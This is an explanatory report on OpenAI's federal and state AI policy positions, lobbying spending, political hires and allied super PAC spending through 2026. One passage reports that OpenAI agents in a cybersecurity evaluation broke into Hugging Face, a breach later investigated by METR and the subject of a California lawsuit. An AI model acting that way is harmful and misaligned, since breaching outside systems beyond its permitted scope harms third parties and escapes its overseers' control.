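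The proposal centered on CAISI. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would evaluate each model and its safeguards and could recommend changes. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

CAISI could not block a release, however. If it missed its deadline for any reason, including a shortage of staff or hardware, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

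In a detailed markup of the plan, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argued that the evaluation would bind companies only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity," and that OpenAI had specified preemption far more fully than the measurements and institutions the rest of the plan depends on. If Congress passed the easy parts first, state laws could disappear before the federal system worked. OpenAI's statement that preemption should come with the framework "in place" partly answers this concern, but the blueprint delays mandatory evaluations until CAISI is ready, so the framework could exist on paper for years without them. Anthropic proposed a stronger system eight days later, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

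In the blueprint, OpenAI also disagreed with the White House. An executive order that same week had set up voluntary reviews of frontier models and put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). OpenAI wanted mandatory reviews run by a civilian body.

### The call for mandatory rules

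In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In August, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53. Fortune (2026) described the request as a break with the assumption that companies always prefer less regulation. One of the rules would require companies to promptly notify any organization whose security their models had breached during development or testing.

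On September 9, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and urged Congress to pass it before adjourning. Until then, he wrote, OpenAI would keep supporting state laws. He endorsed four California bills that had passed the legislature:

- SB 813, to designate independent organizations that can assess AI risks.
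- AB 1405, to set standards for AI auditors.
- SB 1119, to protect children who use companion chatbots.
- AB 1864, to make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen orders under federal standards.

He admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. Newsom signed two of the four, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

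The Next Web argued that the rules OpenAI wants would burden smaller competitors more, because OpenAI already does most of what they would require. Lehane answered that the rules should apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. That would protect most startups, but not one close to catching up with those laboratories. The Next Web also concluded that OpenAI's principle was "which state rules, not whether," and pointed out that the company had said nothing about a Florida proposal for criminal sanctions against AI companies.

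In May, Lehane described the state laws as a way to "create the standards that we originally called for at the federal level." Since January 2025, OpenAI has wanted one set of rules for frontier safety, with federal experts doing the testing. In July 2026, Lehane was still warning states against "mission creep" into national security and highly technical reviews.

OpenAI has largely kept its position on who should write the rules, but it has reversed its position on whether they should be mandatory. In March 2025 it wanted companies to volunteer in exchange for protection from state law. Eighteen months later it wanted binding obligations, outside audits and enforceable penalties, and it was endorsing state bills with no guarantee that Congress would override them. Lehane's September post doesn't mention preemption, although it refers readers to the June blueprint, which does. Trahan's floor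 preemption would test OpenAI's position, because it would set mandatory federal rules without a single national standard.

### The Accord and the California lawsuit

OpenAI got a voluntary agreement from the White House that month. On September 29, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On December 3, the White House said that OpenAI and five other companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

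The audits resemble what OpenAI had asked Congress to require, but the Accord is voluntary, so companies can leave it, and it doesn't preempt state law. At the end of November, Congress still hadn't passed a national standard. It was due to adjourn in December, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Preemption might not have prevented the lawsuit. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would leave generally applicable state law in force, which would preserve much of a state's power to sue after something has gone wrong.

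## How large is OpenAI's Washington operation, and whom has it hired?

OpenAI's federal lobbying has grown quickly but is still small next to that of the largest tech companies. The company reported spending nearly $3 million in 2025, about a ninth of Meta's total, and $1.2 million in the second quarter of 2026, a company record at the time. It has hired policy staff from both parties. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to a super PAC that supports Trump and another $25 million to a network that wants federal law to override state AI rules. Their $50 million is about seven times what OpenAI reported spending on federal lobbying from 2023 through June 2026.

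### Federal lobbying

A company with its own lobbyists files a quarterly report on how much it spent lobbying the federal government and on which issues. The Revolving Door Project puts OpenAI's total for 2023 through 2025 at $5.01 million. The 2023 entry below is that total minus the 2024 and 2025 figures.

| Period | Reported spending | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $0.3 million | First reports |
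| 2024 | Just under $1.8 million | About six times 2023 |
| 2025 | Nearly $3 million | Up about two-thirds |
| First quarter of 2026 | $1.02 million | Up 82% from a year earlier |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $1.2 million | Up 18% from the first quarter |
| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together: about $7.5 million | Combined total up 22% from the second quarter |

OpenAI began federal lobbying only in November 2023, according to Legis1, a site that tracks lobbying, so the jump in 2024 is less significant than it looks. Its spending has kept growing since then. OpenAI spent $560,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and, according to Legis1, $920,000 in the third. In the first half of 2026 it spent $2.22 million, nearly double the total for the first half of 2025.

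The combined figure for the third quarter comes from *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the news division of POGO, a government watchdog group. The three companies' combined spending rose, but OpenAI's own spending could have risen by more or less than 22 percent.

Some published totals are higher than these. The Brennan Center, a liberal law and policy institute, reported that OpenAI spent more than $1.7 million in the first half of 2025, while the quarterly figures imply about $1.2 million. Legis1 put OpenAI's running total at $5.33 million by September 2025, more than the Revolving Door Project's total through December. Double counting is a likely cause, because a company's own report should include what it pays outside lobbying firms, and those firms report the same fees as income. Adding up all the reports therefore counts the fees twice.

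Anthropic and OpenAI each spent about $3 million on lobbying in 2025. Anthropic's spending rose to $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, from $360,000 a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). By the end of June it had spent more than $3.5 million for the year, about 60 percent more than OpenAI. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon for much of that time, and it reported lobbying on defense procurement and supply chain risk. It outspent OpenAI despite having a worse relationship with the administration, which is a good reason not to treat lobbying budgets as a measure of influence.

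Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026 it spent $5.99 million, five times OpenAI's total. But Meta also lobbies on content moderation, digital taxes and online child safety, so the gap on AI alone is probably smaller.

Lobbyist numbers are similarly lopsided. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026. Alphabet and Meta accounted for 174 of them.

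### What the reports leave out

OpenAI disclosed little in its lobbying reports about what it wanted. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 lists $890,000 in spending and gives the issues as artificial intelligence, copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, and privacy. The company lobbied both houses of Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Labor departments. That quarter, Republicans tried to put preemption into the defense bill and Trump signed his order against state AI laws. OpenAI named neither in the report, but "artificial intelligence" is broad enough to cover both, so it is unclear from the filing whether its lobbyists worked on them.

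OpenAI named four in-house lobbyists: Meghan Dorn, Justin Oswald, Chan Park and Matt Rimkunas. Lehane is not on the list. The law requires a company to name only employees who make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their working time on lobbying, so senior executives can meet officials without being named. The Revolving Door Project, citing Axios, notes that Lehane went to the White House in March 2025 to discuss OpenAI's priorities. In June 2026 he attended a meeting on global AI standards at the G7 summit with Trump and three cabinet members.

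Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act's own definitions, the dollar figure covers contacts with federal officials and the work that goes into preparing for them. It leaves out several other ways a company can try to change policy:

- **Public relations and most policy research.** A paper like the Economic Blueprint can shape a debate without anyone reporting its cost, unless the company prepared it for use in lobbying.
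- **State lobbying.** The Revolving Door Project found that OpenAI had reported over $300,000 in California for the 2025–2026 legislative session and nearly $140,000 in New York for 2025. In Illinois it had hired a firm, Zephyr Government Strategies, but had reported no spending by July 2026.
- **Elections and ballot measures.** These have their own disclosure systems. In a California filing from January 2026, OpenAI (2026) named a committee it sponsored, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition.

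Companies also estimate these figures in good faith and round them to the nearest $10,000. They can choose among accounting methods, and the one based on the tax code's definition of lobbying also counts lobbying on state legislation. Comparisons between companies are therefore rough, but the choice of method would not explain a fivefold gap with Meta.

OpenAI has also used several outside firms. Akin Gump and Hogan Lovells registered to lobby for it, and Legis1 lists fees to DLA Piper. The Revolving Door Project also lists Mercury Public Affairs and Miller Strategies, the firm of the Republican fundraiser Jeff Miller. Mercury's lobbyists for OpenAI have included Cheri Bustos, a former Democratic congresswoman from Illinois, according to the lobbying database congress.wiki.

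### Offices and hires

By May 2026 OpenAI had a new office in Washington, where Lehane gave an interview for Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI*. He said AI companies and the government had become so dependent on each other that managing them might require a new kind of public-private hybrid. He worried that bad politics could crush the companies unless they shared the wealth they create, and suggested Alaska's payments to residents from oil and gas revenue as a model.

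The registered lobbyists are a small part of the policy staff. The table lists prominent hires since late 2024, along with Ann O'Leary, who signed the California filing.

| Person | Job at OpenAI | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Aaron Chatterji | Chief economist, from October 2024 | Commerce Department's chief economist under Biden |
| Ann O'Leary | Policy executive | Former chief of staff to Governor Newsom |
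| Jessica Schumer | Policy and partnerships in the Northeast, announced September 2026 | Chief of staff of Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, then Amazon |
| Caulder Harvill-Childs | State policy and partnerships in the Southeast, announced September 2026 | Republican who worked for the speaker of Georgia's House, then Meta |
| Thomas MacLellan | State cyber defense policy, announced September 2026 | National Governors Association and cybersecurity companies |
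| Dan Driscoll | Senior counselor for national security modernization, announced November 2026 | Army secretary under Trump |
| Jill Hazelbaker | Chief corporate affairs officer, from December 2026 | Spokeswoman for John McCain's 2008 presidential campaign, then Google, Snap and Uber |

OpenAI added Republicans to its team after Trump won, in what the Brennan Center describes as a "lobbyist hiring spree" after the election. But it kept hiring Democrats too, and a Democrat still leads global affairs. According to Legis1, the four federal lobbyists have between them worked for Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator, Grace Meng, a Democratic congresswoman, and the Senate Judiciary Committee.

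OpenAI seems to have matched people to the officials they would deal with. The clearest case is the three state hires, which *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) was first to report. OpenAI gave the Southeast to a Republican from Georgia politics and the Northeast to a Democrat from New York whose father, Chuck Schumer, led the Senate's Democrats. O'Leary had worked for the governor who would decide whether to sign California's AI bills. This is ordinary practice for a company with business in many states, and it fits the reverse federalism strategy, which needs governors and legislators of both parties. A few well-known hires can't establish the party balance of the whole staff, but they are better evidence that OpenAI hired from both parties than that it turned to the right.

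Driscoll is the most senior official OpenAI has hired from Trump's second administration. OpenAI announced his newly created role on November 2, 2026, the day before the midterm elections. He will advise on how AI can strengthen national and cyber security, particularly with American allies, and help OpenAI's teams understand what national security institutions need.

The Pentagon is already an OpenAI customer, and Driscoll had left it only two months before OpenAI hired him. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, reports that Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, thought the appointment could raise conflict-of-interest concerns. Federal law restricts how former senior officials may lobby their old departments for at least a year after they leave, but it doesn't stop them from working for a company that sells to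 those departments. OpenAI described Driscoll's job as advice rather than sales, but he recently oversaw the Army's resources and modernization and so knows a great deal about what it might buy.

Hazelbaker's appointment relieves Lehane of the communications work he had been covering, but OpenAI announced no change to his role as head of global affairs. According to Forlini, she will report to Brockman and had turned down the job in the spring. As of November, she was joining to lead communications, but the "corporate affairs" in her title can include government relations at some companies, so the division of work could still shift.

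### Brockman's money and Leading the Future

Brockman's political giving is separate from OpenAI's lobbying, both legally and by the company's account. He and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump, a gift that *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* also covers. The gift could still earn OpenAI goodwill, since the administration knows Brockman is the company's president, but the gift alone doesn't show that OpenAI got anything in return.

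The couple's other $25 million went to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. That was about a third of the network's funding, according to the Revolving Door Project, though the share will have changed as other donors gave. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz is another major funder. The Brennan Center also names Ron Conway, an investor who backed Kamala Harris in 2024, and Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir cofounder who gave $1 million to Musk's pro-Trump super PAC.

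Like OpenAI's policy team, the network works with both parties. It supports Democrats through its Think Big arm and Republicans through its American Mission arm. By early July 2026, Think Big had spent over $15 million across 10 Democratic House races, and American Mission had spent over $8 million across 18 Republican House and Senate races.

About half of the Democratic money went into one primary. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and ran for Congress on AI safety. Bores got 35 percent of the vote and lost to Micah Lasher by just over 4,000 votes. The money may have decided a race that close, although Lasher also had the endorsement of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman.

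The Revolving Door Project calls setting up Leading the Future one of Lehane's first acts at OpenAI, but it bases this on a Wall Street Journal report that he took part in "initial conversations" about the need to help shape industry-friendly policies, which is weaker than the claim. The dates don't fit well either, since the network registered its Republican arm in August 2025, a year after his promotion. His work on Fairshake, which used much the same approach for crypto, makes it plausible that he helped with the idea, but doesn't show that he ran the network.

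On June 1, 2026, OpenAI's global affairs team said that the company neither directs the network nor has any view of how it operates. The Revolving Door Project thinks this contradicts Lehane's early involvement and Brockman's donations, but the statement could be literally true. Lehane could have discussed the idea without directing what came of it, and Brockman could have donated as a private citizen. The statement is less convincing as evidence that OpenAI keeps its distance from the network, because it doesn't cover what Brockman, the company's president, knows about the group he helps fund or says to it.

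OpenAI and the super PAC Leading the Future seem to want different things. OpenAI says it supports state frontier safety laws and had asked California to strengthen one of them, but Leading the Future spends heavily to get a national framework that would override state rules.

Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argues that OpenAI's positions are consistent once its request for mandatory federal rules is included, because they all concern "who holds the pen." This explains how a company can support state laws it helped write and still prefer one federal law that it also helped write. But it doesn't explain the campaign against Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act. OpenAI counts that act among the laws its strategy rests on, yet its president's money helped defeat him. Other politicians considering an AI bill could reasonably conclude that OpenAI's endorsement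 won't protect them.

### The midterms and the 2028 memo

Quartz (2026) reported that the AI industry had committed at least $265 million through super PACs by July. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's campaign groups did poorly while pro-safety groups did well. It also concluded that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The losses are therefore weak evidence that voters were punishing candidates for the industry's support. A Democratic wave would have hurt many of the Republicans American Mission backed, whatever their views on AI.

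OpenAI was already preparing for a less friendly Washington. Two days before the vote, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Behind the Curtain* that the company was planning a post-election push in the capital, where they expected AI companies to face harsher treatment. The next day, Politico published a memo by Lehane, "2028: The AI Election."

In it, Lehane compares 2028 to 1932, when Franklin Roosevelt won the presidency and then created the New Deal. He recommends that candidates take a "third path" between letting AI advance "without speed limits" and leaving it "in the hands of a self-appointed elite." He poses five questions for them, on safety and human control, taxes, children and jobs, affordability, and competition with China.

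Lehane's sharpest warning is about data centers. By early October, he writes, one in five ads by Democratic candidates or groups mentioned them. Ads critical of data centers ran mainly in Michigan, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Texas, all of which except Pennsylvania have Stargate sites. Lehane imagines Democratic candidates raising their hands for a data center moratorium at an early 2028 event, and the United States losing its lead to China six months later for lack of computing power. He thinks this could become "the 2028 version of the 2002 vote to go to war in Iraq." Hillary Clinton's vote for that war hurt her in the 2008 Democratic primaries.

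Lehane also writes that OpenAI's analysts found likely Chinese influence operations blaming AI construction for higher electricity bills. Even if the analysts are right, that wouldn't show that the complaint is false or that most people making it got it from China. OpenAI needs those data centers, so it has a direct interest in the advice.

The memo's polling is less favorable to the industry than Lehane suggests. According to Stanciuc's summary, Lehane reports that 66 percent of voters support continued AI development and 24 percent favor a pause. The 66 percent includes 53 percent who want stronger safeguards. Only 13 percent want development to continue without them, just over half the share who favor a pause.
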